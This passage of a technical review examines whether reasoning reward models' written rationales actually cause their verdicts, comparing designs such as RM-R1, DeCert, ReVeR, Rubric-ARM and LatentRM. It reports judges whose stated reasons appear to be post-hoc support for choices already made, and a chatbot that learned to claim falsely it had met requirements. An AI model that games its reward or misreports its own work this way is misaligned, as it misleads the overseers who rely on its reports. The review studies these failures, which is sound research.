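They establish the first two but not the third. A probe might detect from a judge's activations which response is written in French, but that wouldn't show that the language affected the verdict. Patching gives stronger evidence, but it replaces many pieces of information at once, so a flipped verdict doesn't show which piece was responsible.

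Going by the described method, these judges did not write any reasons first. Mukherjee and Sitaram took the verdict from the probabilities of the possible answers at the point of decision. The depth result therefore concerns how far through the network's layers a decision forms, not whether it forms before or after a written rationale. Their appendix lists a figure of about 0.80 under "CoT pre-commit", which sounds like the share of verdicts that judges settled before reasoning, but the appendix doesn't explain the test.

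In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small models judged pairs of responses from JudgeBench, writing brief reasoning and a confidence score before each verdict. Swapping the order of the two responses changed which one the judge chose in 32 to 50 per cent of pairs. In a check on 100 pairs, repeating the same order never changed the choice.

A probe that read the activations just before the first verdict could partly predict which pairs would flip. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, it scored the flipped pair higher 62 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. It did better than a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the probabilities of the two verdicts and the lengths of the responses. It also worked on a second benchmark without further training.

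The probe's timing limits what this can show about written reasons. It read the activations after the reasoning but before the verdict, so the judge could have become sensitive to order while writing. Shaik and colleagues say that their results are predictive and don't show that the judge used the information. To learn whether the verdict was settled before the reasoning, someone would have to apply a similar probe before the first word of the rationale.

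### The test that is missing

A non-exhaustive search found no direct causal tests of the rationales written by RM-R1 or any other trained reasoning reward model. Kawabata and Sugawara's experiment with good and bad rubrics comes close, but it put the rubrics in the judges' prompts. Chen and colleagues have released RM-R1's weights, so other researchers could run a direct test.

They could start by finding the point at which the verdict settles. *LIFT* (2025) gives a suitable measure, the fall in the log-probability of the answer *a* when a step *i* and everything after it are removed from the reasoning:

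$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that RM-R1 judges the sickle-cell pair and gives B a probability of 0.99 at the end. It gives B 0.60 when made to answer at once, and 0.62 when made to answer straight after the rubric. Removing all the reasoning therefore lowers the natural log of B's probability by 0.50, and removing only the evaluation lowers it by 0.47. The evaluation, rather than the rubric, would then account for nearly all of the reasoning's effect. If RM-R1 had already given B 0.97 before writing anything, neither would have mattered much.

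Removing the rationale might change RM-R1's verdicts simply because the model never learned to answer without one. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, addresses this problem by comparing full reasoning with both shortened reasoning and neutral filler. If a page of filler leads to the same verdicts as a page of evaluation, the verdicts don't depend on the evaluation's content.

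The next step would be to change what the rationale says. Edits near the end are of little use, because the verdict would probably follow the text immediately before it. A harder test would be to edit the rubric, for instance by moving weight from accuracy to comprehensiveness, and let the judge write the rest. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning would serve as a control. The test would work best on pairs where each response is better at something, since no reasonable rubric could favor a plainly wrong answer.

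Even a rubric that passed all these tests might not reveal what drove the verdict, because something else could have determined the rubric. Researchers could test for this by combining the edits with a cue. Suppose they add a label dating response A to 2025. Let *x*₀ be the input without the label and *x*₁ the input with it, and let *j*₀ and *j*₁ be the rationales that RM-R1 writes for each. They could then paste each rationale into the other run and measure *V*(*x*, *j*), the probability that the judge chooses A. The label's total effect splits into two parts:

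$$V(x_1,j_1) - V(x_0,j_0) = \underbrace{V(x_1,j_0) - V(x_0,j_0)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{V(x_1,j_1) - V(x_1,j_0)}_{\text{through the rationale}}$$

If the judge chose A with probability 0.30 without the label, 0.35 with the label and the old rationale, and 0.80 with the label and the new rationale, the label's direct effect would be 0.05 and its effect through the rationale would be 0.45. Researchers would need to average over many pairs and many sampled rationales, since RM-R1 can write different reasons for the same input.

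In that example the written reasons did cause the verdict, but the date had shaped the reasons. The judge might have seen the label, written a rubric that favoured A's strengths, and then followed it faithfully. Deleting or shortening the rationale would change the verdict, so the rationale would count as causally important even though it doesn't mention the date.

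## Designs that tie the score to the stated reasons

RM-R1's verdict can depend on its written reasons, but nothing in its design ensures that it does. Developers have tried to strengthen this connection in two ways. Some keep the same kind of judge and train it to write reasons that better support its verdict. Others change the architecture so that a formula or a second model computes the score from the written reasons.

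### Grading the rationale as an argument

In October 2026, *Judging the Justification* introduced DeCert, a method that changes only the training. DeCert grades the rationale as an argument for the verdict, so it needs only preference labels, not the lists of human experts' reasons that RationaleRM's combined reward requires for comparison.

The judge has to write in a fixed format. For each criterion, it makes an observation about each response, names a winner or a tie, and explains its choice. It then combines the criteria in a short paragraph and chooses A or B. The weights come from a table, whereas RM-R1 sets its own. For code and science questions, correctness gets 40 per cent of the weight, following instructions 25, completeness 20 and clarity 15.

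DeCert splits the rationale into separate claims and links each claim to the ones that support it. Suppose answers A and B both calculate how long light takes to travel a certain distance. The claim "B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying" supports "B's answer is wrong", which supports "A is better on correctness". DeCert scores the resulting graph of the argument for soundness, coverage and decision support.

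For soundness, a verifier rates how well the evidence supports each claim (*g*) and how well the claim follows from those beneath it (*ℓ*), both from 0 to 1. The validity of claim *j* is the lowest product of the two anywhere in its chain, which includes the claim itself and everything it rests on:

$$q_j = \min_{h \in \text{chain}(j)} g_h\,\ell_h$$

If the conclusion about correctness rates 0.95 but the observation about dividing rates only 0.4, the conclusion gets 0.4. Each criterion takes the score of its weakest claim, and soundness is the weighted geometric mean across criteria. Correctness has a weight of 0.4 for a science question, so if it scores 0.4 and every other criterion scores 1, soundness is 0.4 to the power 0.4, or about 0.69.

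Coverage is low when a rationale makes true claims but leaves out the issues that matter. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and both responses, without the rationale, then lists up to six issues that should influence the choice and rates each one's importance from 1 to 3. Coverage is the share of this list, weighted by importance, that the rationale addresses with valid claims.

Decision support measures whether the verdict follows from the reasons. For each criterion *k*, the verified claims place A's lead somewhere in an interval, on a scale from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, the interval covers the whole scale. Let *ω*ₖ be the criterion's weight, *m*ₖ the middle of its interval and *h*ₖ half the interval's width. Let *v* be 1 if the judge chose A and −1 if it chose B. The worst case for the verdict that is still compatible with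 the rationale is

$$B(v) = \sum_k \omega_k\,(v\,m_k - h_k)$$

The half-width measures how uncertain A's lead is, and it always counts against the verdict. Decision support is (1 + *B*)/2, which puts the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the judge chose A and the two criteria have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. According to the claims, A leads by 0.2 to 0.6 on the first criterion. The result then depends on what the rationale establishes about the second criterion.

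| Second criterion | Sum of middles | Uncertainty | Worst case | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unstated | 0.24 | 0.52 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| An explicit tie | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| A is better | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

If the judge leaves out the second criterion, B could be far enough ahead on it to win overall. If the judge states a tie on that criterion, A wins even in the worst case. DeCert keeps the weights fixed and tries every score the rationale permits, whereas Pan and colleagues tested whether a rubric supports a verdict by trying every permitted weighting of fixed scores.

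The overall quality score is the geometric mean of the three parts (the cube root of their product). A judgment that scores 1, 1 and 0 therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67.

DeCert tests its scoring on 2,000 edited judgments. The overall score fell noticeably for 89.5 per cent of those with invented evidence and 92.0 per cent of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4 per cent of those with key issues removed.

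Coverage is probably the weakest part, because it depends on GPT-4o-mini's list of issues. On 500 human-annotated cases, the lists recovered only 29 per cent of the reference issues, and the larger GPT-4o did little better. A rationale may therefore lose marks for omitting something no person would have mentioned.

Decision support has a different problem. It is highest when the judge prefers the winning response on every criterion. With the weights for science questions, a judge that prefers A on all four criteria gets 1, while one that prefers B on clarity and A on the rest gets 0.85. Soundness should penalise a false claim that A is clearer, but clarity is partly a matter of opinion and hard to verify. In the editing test, adding a true secondary advantage of the losing response noticeably lowered the overall score in 16.5 per cent of cases.

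### Learning from two correct verdicts

For each training question, the team collected eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When some verdicts were right and others wrong, it paired the best judgment with the worst, using a score that always ranks a correct verdict above a wrong one. When all the verdicts were right, it paired the best-reasoned judgment with the worst-reasoned one, as long as their quality scores differed by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from these all-correct groups, which give RM-R1's reinforcement learning no training signal.

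One of these pairs concerns the light question, for which response A correctly gives 6.62 hours and response B gives about five minutes. Both judgments choose A, but one identifies B's conversion error, while the other describes B's five minutes as "factually correct" and prefers A largely for its presentation. Both get full marks for decision support. The first judgment scores 0.94 for soundness and 0.98 overall, and the second scores 0.23 and 0.49.

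The judge first imitates the best judgments. It then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text. The team compared this judge with others trained on the same data source, with the correctness of the verdict as the only training signal.

| Base model | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
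|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome-only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Outcome-only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |

The paper's headline gain is larger, at up to 14.8 points in position-consistent accuracy. It comes from HelpSteer3, where Llama rose from 45.2 to 60.0 per cent and Qwen from 53.6 to 62.9. But these gains are measured against the untrained base models, so they include whatever ordinary training on verdicts would have added. On RM-Bench, adding the pairs in which both verdicts were correct raised Llama's position-consistent accuracy by 6.2 points over outcome-only training, from 46.7 to 52.9 per cent.

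Even that gain may be fragile. When the team combined the three scores with an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, the same measure fell to 43.0 per cent, below outcome-only training. Either the choice of average matters a lot or results vary considerably between runs.

The evidence that the reasons improved is stronger. DeCert used no human reasons in training, but it raised a score for matching human reasons from 0.21 to 0.26, and most of that gain came from the pairs with two correct verdicts. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5 to 3.3 per cent of reasons. The team also edited 1,000 responses to change an important issue and checked whether the rationale changed accordingly. Llama's rationale did so in 88.9 per cent of cases, up from 64.5 per cent.

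That last test shows that the rationale depends on the responses, but not that the verdict depends on the rationale. The trained judge writes its text and then picks a letter, as RM-R1 does, and nothing grades the argument at that point. The length-biased judge in the Berlin Wall example could score close to 1 on all three parts of DeCert. *Judging the Justification* acknowledges that its results don't establish faithfulness to the model's internal decision process.

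### Calculating the score from the criteria

If a program calculates the score from the judge's ratings on each criterion, the judge can't pick a winner that contradicts those ratings. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, a language model reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. RM-R1 is closer to the implicit kind, although it writes the rubric itself and outputs a choice rather than a score.

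Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built a reward model called ReVeR that uses explicit aggregation. One 4-billion-parameter model writes the rubric from the user's request alone. Its criteria are either hard rules, which state explicit requirements, or principles, which a response can satisfy to a degree. A second model judges each response separately. It scores every hard rule 0 or 1 and every principle from 0 to 100, and it can run short Python programs to check things like word counts. A fixed formula then gives the total:

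$$S = \text{number of hard rules met} + \frac{\text{average principle score}}{101}$$

The principles together can add at most 100/101 to the score, slightly less than one hard rule adds, so a response that meets more hard rules always wins and the principles only break ties.

In one case, a user asks for a college with open enrolment and regional accreditation, forbids the words "DuPage" and "Dade", and wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Neither response names a college. Response A contains 16 p's and response B contains 13.

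| Criterion | Type | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a named college that qualifies | Hard rule | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids the forbidden words | Hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Contains at least 15 p's | Hard rule | 1 | 0 |
| Any claims about the college are accurate | Hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Reads as a coherent recommendation | Principle | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.10 | 2.00 |

The experts also preferred A. Readers can see that the letter count decided the outcome, and they can check the count. If the judge had given B the point for its p's, readers would know which entry to correct and could work out the new total.

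ReVeR's training also avoids making a model justify a known answer, which o3 had to do for RM-R1. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote each rubric without seeing any responses, and judged the two responses separately without seeing the label. Liu and Wang used the label only afterwards, to keep the 30,310 of 41,388 examples in which the preferred response had scored higher. This filter checks only which response scored higher, so it can keep examples with the right outcome but wrong criterion scores.

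### Rewarding the rubric writer for verdicts

Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding rubrics that led the fixed judge to score the preferred response higher. Average accuracy across 11 sets of pairs rose from 68.1 to 69.1 per cent. The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 65.6 per cent. ReVeR did best on instruction-following tests, which suit its countable rules. RM-R1 still did better on ordinary chat, scoring 95.3 per cent on RewardBench to ReVeR's 85.4.

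The rubrics themselves got worse. Their agreement with RubricBench's rubrics, which experts wrote from the request alone, fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction-following prompts and from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts. These are F1 scores, which combine how many expert criteria a rubric recovers with how many of its own criteria match. A language model decided which criteria matched, but the types of criteria changed as well. Hard rules fell from 66.1 to 52.5 per cent of the instruction-following criteria, and the lost criteria included plain requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Words such as "accurately" and "organized" became more common.

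The reward probably explains this. A rubric earned nothing if the two responses tied, so general principles, which were scored from 0 to 100 and produced fewer ties than yes-or-no rules, were a safe way to earn it. But after this training, verdicts decided by principles were right only 46.5 per cent of the time on RubricBench's instruction-following pairs. Outcome-only training made written reasons worse in several of the earlier experiments, and here it made rubrics worse too, even though a formula calculated the total score from them.

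### Separate rubric writers without a formula

Other systems separate the rubric writer from the judge but leave the final choice to the judge. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues created training rubrics by showing GPT-4.1-mini a request with its chosen and rejected responses and asking what made the chosen one better. They told it to turn each difference into a general principle, and they kept a rubric only if a language model using it reached the labelled verdict.

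The trained rubric writer is given only the request, so it can't tailor its criteria to a particular pair of responses. But it was trained on rubrics from a model that had been shown which response was preferred. If annotators often preferred the more thorough response, the writer may learn to include thoroughness as a criterion even when the answer should be brief. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the preference data may carry over into the rubrics.

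The judge, Rubric-RM, picks the most objective criterion as a "gatekeeper", assesses both responses on every criterion, then writes a summary and names the winner. No program calculates the winner from these assessments, so the judge can still name one that they don't support.

Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, starts from the same kind of data. It trains the rubric writer and the judge in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. Both are rewarded for a correct verdict. The judge is also rewarded for explaining its assessment of each criterion before giving its verdict. Without this additional reward, average accuracy fell from 74.8 to 72.6 per cent. The reward makes the judge discuss the whole rubric, but it doesn't check whether the discussion is correct or whether the verdict follows from it.

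On the college question, Rubric-ARM's rubric contained the same rule about the letter p as ReVeR's, but its judge preferred B whichever response came first. With the responses in their original order, the judge wrote that only B had enough p's. With the order reversed, it wrote that neither had enough but that B came closer. Both claims were wrong. Because the choice stayed the same while the stated facts changed, the reasons look more like support for a choice the judge had already made than its cause, though repeated miscounting could produce the same pattern.

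In another case the rubric was at fault. A user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. Experts preferred the response that asked for the missing details. Rubric-ARM's rubric had a hard rule requiring the response to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the request doesn't say that 120,000 is an annual amount. Its judge chose the response that assumed a 3 per cent rate and made an arithmetic error. Writing a rubric before seeing the responses prevents one kind of bias, but the writer can still misread the request.

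### A scalar model that reads the reasons

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRM, which combines a generative reward model with a scalar one. The generator writes a rubric, evaluates each response and scores it from 0 to 10. The scalar model then reads the question, the responses and the generator's text, and produces its own score for each response. Only the scalar model's scores are used as the reward.

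The two models train together. The scalar model learns to rank the responses correctly, and the generator is rewarded for rationales that help the scalar model do so. With two responses, the reward is the log of the Bradley-Terry probability that the scalar model assigns to the correct choice, given the rationale.

Suppose the scalar model puts the chosen response ahead by 2 when given one rationale and by 0.5 when given another. The rewards are −0.13 and −0.47, so training reinforces the first rationale and discourages the second, although both led to the right choice.

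LatentRM scored 82.8 per cent on RM-Bench. A version that rewarded the generator for its own written ranking scored 81.7, and a scalar model without written reasoning scored 75.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the one-point difference may be chance. The seven-point difference is better evidence that the written reasoning helps the scalar model, although the model without it also had to score each response without seeing the others.

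A developer who reads the rationales still can't be sure what produced the score. When the generator's written scores favoured the wrong response, the scalar model often scored the right one higher. A log could therefore show written scores of 6 for A and 8 for B beside a higher reward for A. Lee and colleagues take these corrections as evidence that the scalar model uses the reasoning without simply copying the written scores. They may be right, but the scalar model also receives the responses as input, so it could have ignored the reasoning in these cases. Giving it a different rationale for the same responses would help show whether the reasoning affects its score.

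The reward also doesn't require the text to be true, so training will reinforce a false sentence if it reliably helps the scalar model rank responses correctly.

The designs therefore offer different guarantees.

| Design | Can the responses shape the criteria? | What produces the final result | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCert | No, they come from a table | The judge's last token | Nothing about the verdict's causes |
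| Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM | No | The judge's last token | The same rubric can serve every response to a request |
| ReVeR | No | A fixed formula | The total follows from the criterion scores, and the order of the two responses can't affect it |
| LatentRM | Yes | A scalar model that reads the responses and the reasons | The scalar model has the reasons available |

### What a calculated total leaves open

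ReVeR has the strongest guarantee, but it covers only the last step. The formula doesn't explain why the judge gave a principle 80 points instead of 60. In the college case, the judge gave response A 10 points and response B none for reading as a coherent recommendation, although neither recommended anything. This didn't change the result, because the hard rules had already settled it. But the two responses tie on hard rules in about 41 per cent of benchmark pairs, and in those pairs small differences like this one decide the winner.

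Suppose two responses tie on hard rules, and the judge raises the longer response's score on each principle by five points. Its explanations discuss clarity, usefulness and depth but never mention length. The formula adds the scores correctly, yet length has decided the verdict. The mismatch between reasons and results is now in the scores for each principle instead of the overall verdict.

A hidden preference can influence several criteria at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in 12 LLM judges of student essays. The judges' scores for different traits had an average residual correlation of 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. On two other sets of essays, no LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a common precaution, showing the judge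 one criterion at a time. ReVeR's judge scores all the criteria for a response in one text, so one impression could affect every score.

The response itself can also influence the criterion scores. After Liu and Wang trained a chatbot with Rubric-ARM as the reward model, 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test ended with an explicit claim to have met the requirements, compared with one from the original chatbot. The share of prompts on which it met every requirement fell from 72.1 to 63.4 per cent. Chatbots trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims, perhaps because a claim can't change the count that a program returns. However, the Rubric-ARM paper reports that the same kind of training improved the same chatbot on the same test, so the failure may depend on the training questions or settings. Running a program isn't foolproof, since the judge writes the program and decides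 how to use its output.

Adding up the criterion scores creates problems even if every score is right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a simple sum ignores how criteria depend on one another. ReVeR's college rubric has this fault, because both responses earned a full point for accurate claims about a college that neither had named.

A simple sum also lets a response make up for an important failure by meeting easier criteria, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Under ReVeR's formula, a response that named a suitable college but contained only 14 p's would have tied with A on hard rules, despite being far more useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this by setting the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. This works only if the rubric marks the right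 criteria as essential.

Stated weights can mislead readers about how much each criterion matters, even when a program applies them exactly. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence, because a judge's scores for good and bad answers differ more on some criteria than on others. Suppose accuracy and tone each get half the weight. The judge gives accurate answers 0.6 and inaccurate ones 0.4, but gives a pleasant tone 0.9 and an unpleasant one 0.1. Accuracy then changes the total by 0.1 and tone changes it by 0.4, so tone counts four times as much.

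A sum can also encourage padding, since each extra criterion a response meets adds to the reward. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares explicit and implicit aggregation in training a medical model. After 200 steps, the model trained with explicit aggregation had the higher raw score on the harder part of the HealthBench benchmark, 56.2 against 50.5, but its answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, it scored 3.8, and the model trained with implicit aggregation scored 31.9. The developers chose implicit aggregation for its shorter answers, although it doesn't produce a total that anyone could recalculate.

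## Accuracy, cost and use in training compared with scalar reward models

If writing out reasons makes a judge more accurate, developers may want even unfaithful reasons. Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with scalar models on three benchmarks. The last column averages the three scores.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
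| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's model | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen-Instruct | Reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen-Instruct | Reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |

The best RM-R1 model beats INF-ORM, the strongest scalar model in the comparison, by an average of 2.7 points across three benchmarks. All of that lead comes from RM-Bench, since INF-ORM scores higher on the other two. Within RM-Bench, mathematics and code account for more than four fifths of the gap.

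| RM-Bench domain | INF-ORM, 70B | RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's model | RM-R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.6 | 91.8 | 26.2 |
| Code | 56.8 | 74.1 | 17.3 |
| Chat | 66.3 | 74.2 | 7.9 |
| Safety | 94.8 | 95.4 | 0.6 |

RM-R1 is also more accurate than INF-ORM on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, in which the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one (76.7 per cent against 44.8 per cent).

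On RewardBench's reasoning section, however, INF-ORM scores 99.1 per cent and RM-R1 96.8. The formatting clues in some of the mathematics pairs may have helped INF-ORM. INF-ORM also leads by 91.0 to 80.3 on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, where formatting is a less obvious explanation.

Apart from whether they write reasons, the models differ in their preference data and starting models. INF-ORM started from Llama 3.1 and RM-R1 from one of DeepSeek's reasoning models. A judge that starts out better at mathematics will find more mathematical errors. Size also matters, because the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models do worse than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Jiao and colleagues noticed the same weakness in JudgeLRM, another small reasoning judge, which averages 64.3 on these benchmarks and trails even weak scalar models.

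### The same base model and the same data

Before building their hybrid, LatentRM, Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a scalar model and a generative one from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,201 examples. They tested both on held-out examples from the same sources, on RM-Bench, and on PPE Correctness, a set of hard questions with checkable answers. On the held-out examples, they measured Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a model ranks the responses in the correct order and −1 if it reverses them.

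| Test | Scalar | Generative, before training | Generative, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples (tau) | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.588 |
| RM-Bench, average | 75.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.1% | 85.0% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| PPE Correctness, average | 65.8% | 67.2% | 64.0% |
| PPE, mathematics | 76.1% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| PPE, code | 59.5% | 56.9% | 50.0% |
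| PPE, following instructions | 64.1% | 53.2% | 52.3% |

The generative model had most of its advantage in mathematics before it was trained as a judge. The base model could already work through a problem and check the answers against its own, while the scalar model had to score each answer without writing anything down. In code, the generative model has almost no advantage on RM-Bench and does worse than the scalar model on PPE. Much of RM-R1's 17-point lead in code may therefore come from its base model.

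The scalar model was clearly better on examples like those it had trained on. Lee and colleagues think one reason is that scores written as text are less flexible than a number the model computes directly. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gap of under two points on PPE may be noise, but the gaps in mathematics are too large to be noise.

### Scalar models have caught up

Newer scalar models have overtaken RM-R1 on its best benchmark. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared several kinds of judge. It took most of its figures from the original papers but used its own runs of RM-R1 on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

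| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's model | Reasoning | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General model, prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted, with tools and reference material | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

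RM-R1's score on RewardBench 2 may understate its ability. The benchmark offers four responses to most questions, and RM-R1 can compare only two at a time. Malik and colleagues also included a section on questions with several correct answers, which favors models that can give equal scores over models that must pick a winner. These differences don't explain RM-R1's result on RM-Bench, where a model a quarter of its size beats it by nine points.

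The first Skywork model in Chen and colleagues' comparison and the Skywork-V2 model above both put a scalar head on Llama 3.1 8B, but the first scores 46.6 per cent on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons and the second 86.5. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a further version, trained on 40 million preference pairs, at 93.5 per cent on those comparisons and 96.0 overall. So scalar models can learn to resist elaborate wrong answers without writing reasons, given enough good data. The choice of base model also matters a lot. A Skywork-V2 model of the same size built on Qwen3 averages 82.6 on RM-Bench, ten points below the Llama version.

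The best prompted systems are about level with the best scalar models in this comparison, and an ordinary 27-billion-parameter chat model beats RM-R1 without any reward-model training. Accuracy alone is therefore no longer a strong argument for reasoning, though reasoning may still be the cheaper way for a developer with few preference pairs to get an accurate reward model.

### What the reasoning costs

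A scalar model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score in one pass through the network. RM-R1 reads the prompt and both responses, then writes its output one token at a time, and each token requires another pass. Chen and colleagues allow it up to 8,192 tokens per judgment but don't report how many it uses on average.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for judges its team trained from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The most thorough judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning. Two judges trained to reason more briefly averaged 200 and 43 tokens, and agreed with the reference judge less often.

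Chen and colleagues accept that reasoning is slower, but argue that training can avoid most of the delay if the judge grades one batch of answers while the chatbot writes the next. The total time is then the longer of the two stages instead of their sum. They also point out that a reasoning model, unlike a scalar model, can spend more computation on harder cases.

The overlap saves waiting time but not hardware. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 processors to train the chatbot and another 32 just to run the judge, for about 120 hours, so judging took roughly 3,800 processor-hours for one training run. With the overlap, the chatbot also writes each batch before it has learned from the previous one.

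Judging answers in pairs multiplies the computation needed. GRPO, the algorithm used to train RM-R1 and commonly used to train chatbots, compares several answers to the same prompt. A scalar model can score eight answers in eight passes, while a pairwise judge needs 28 judgments to compare them all with each other, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders. At about 1,000 tokens per judgment, that is 28,000 to 56,000 tokens per prompt. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored each answer separately.

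### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a number for every answer, and RM-R1 outputs only A or B. One workaround is to compare each answer *o* with a fixed reference answer and use the probability of the verdict token as the reward:

$$r(x,o) = P(\text{verdict} = A \mid x,\, o,\, o_{\text{ref}})$$

This works poorly for a judge that reasons first. After writing a page of argument in favour of A, the judge gives A a probability close to 1, even if A is only slightly better. Suppose all eight answers beat the reference and get rewards between 0.997 and 0.999. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so it would turn these meaningless differences into strong training signals.

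Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, short for ranking-based reward construction, use the verdicts themselves instead. In one version, each answer plays every other answer to the same prompt, and its reward is its number of wins times a constant α:

$$r(x,o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

With four answers and consistent verdicts, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A second version counts each answer's wins against a set of "anchor" answers written by a fixed earlier model.

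Verdicts can also contradict each other in a cycle. RRC handles this by running the judge several times on each pair and looking for the ranking that overrides the fewest votes. Say A beats B by 8 votes to 0, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The order A, B, C overrides six votes, five for C over A and one for C over B. Every other order overrides more, so RRC would choose A, B, C.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each kind of reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 27.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.4 on Arena Hard v2, two benchmarks of open-ended requests. These are its scores after training, using judges of two sizes.

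| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B judge | AlpacaEval 2, 8B judge | Arena Hard v2, 3B judge | Arena Hard v2, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 30.5 | 33.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Generative model, token probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Generative model, wins against each other | 36.4 | 38.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 |

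Counting wins made the generative judge much more useful. Its advantage over the scalar model is harder to interpret, because the generative judge learned from the written explanations in HelpSteer3, while the scalar model learned only from the preference labels. The table also doesn't include a scalar model with its scores converted to ranks, so some of the advantage could come from using ranks.

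Win counts from a tournament with consistent verdicts don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, although Wang and colleagues say they do. Four answers always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the best one is slightly better than the rest or the only correct one. Anchors reflect these differences better, since an excellent answer might beat all eight anchors and a mediocre one only two. But they save comparisons only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as answers. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while a full tournament takes 28.

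*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the tournament version independently. With the same judge and the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot, RRC's tournament averaged 61.8 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.8 when the judge scored each answer separately against a rubric. The paper's own method, which holds a separate tournament for each criterion, averaged 63.0. It needs 140 judgments per prompt for five criteria and eight answers. Asking about all the criteria at once reduced that to 28 and still averaged 62.2. The same model served as both the training judge and the benchmark judge, so some of these gains may come from learning what that model rates highly.

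### Reasoning judges in real training runs

A judge's benchmark score is only indirect evidence of how good a chatbot it will train. Liu and colleagues tested judges directly by training chatbots with them. They first had a reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score a large set of answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges output only a score. Others were trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning, much as RM-R1's Qwen variants were. The team then trained chatbots with each judge and had the reference judge score the results.

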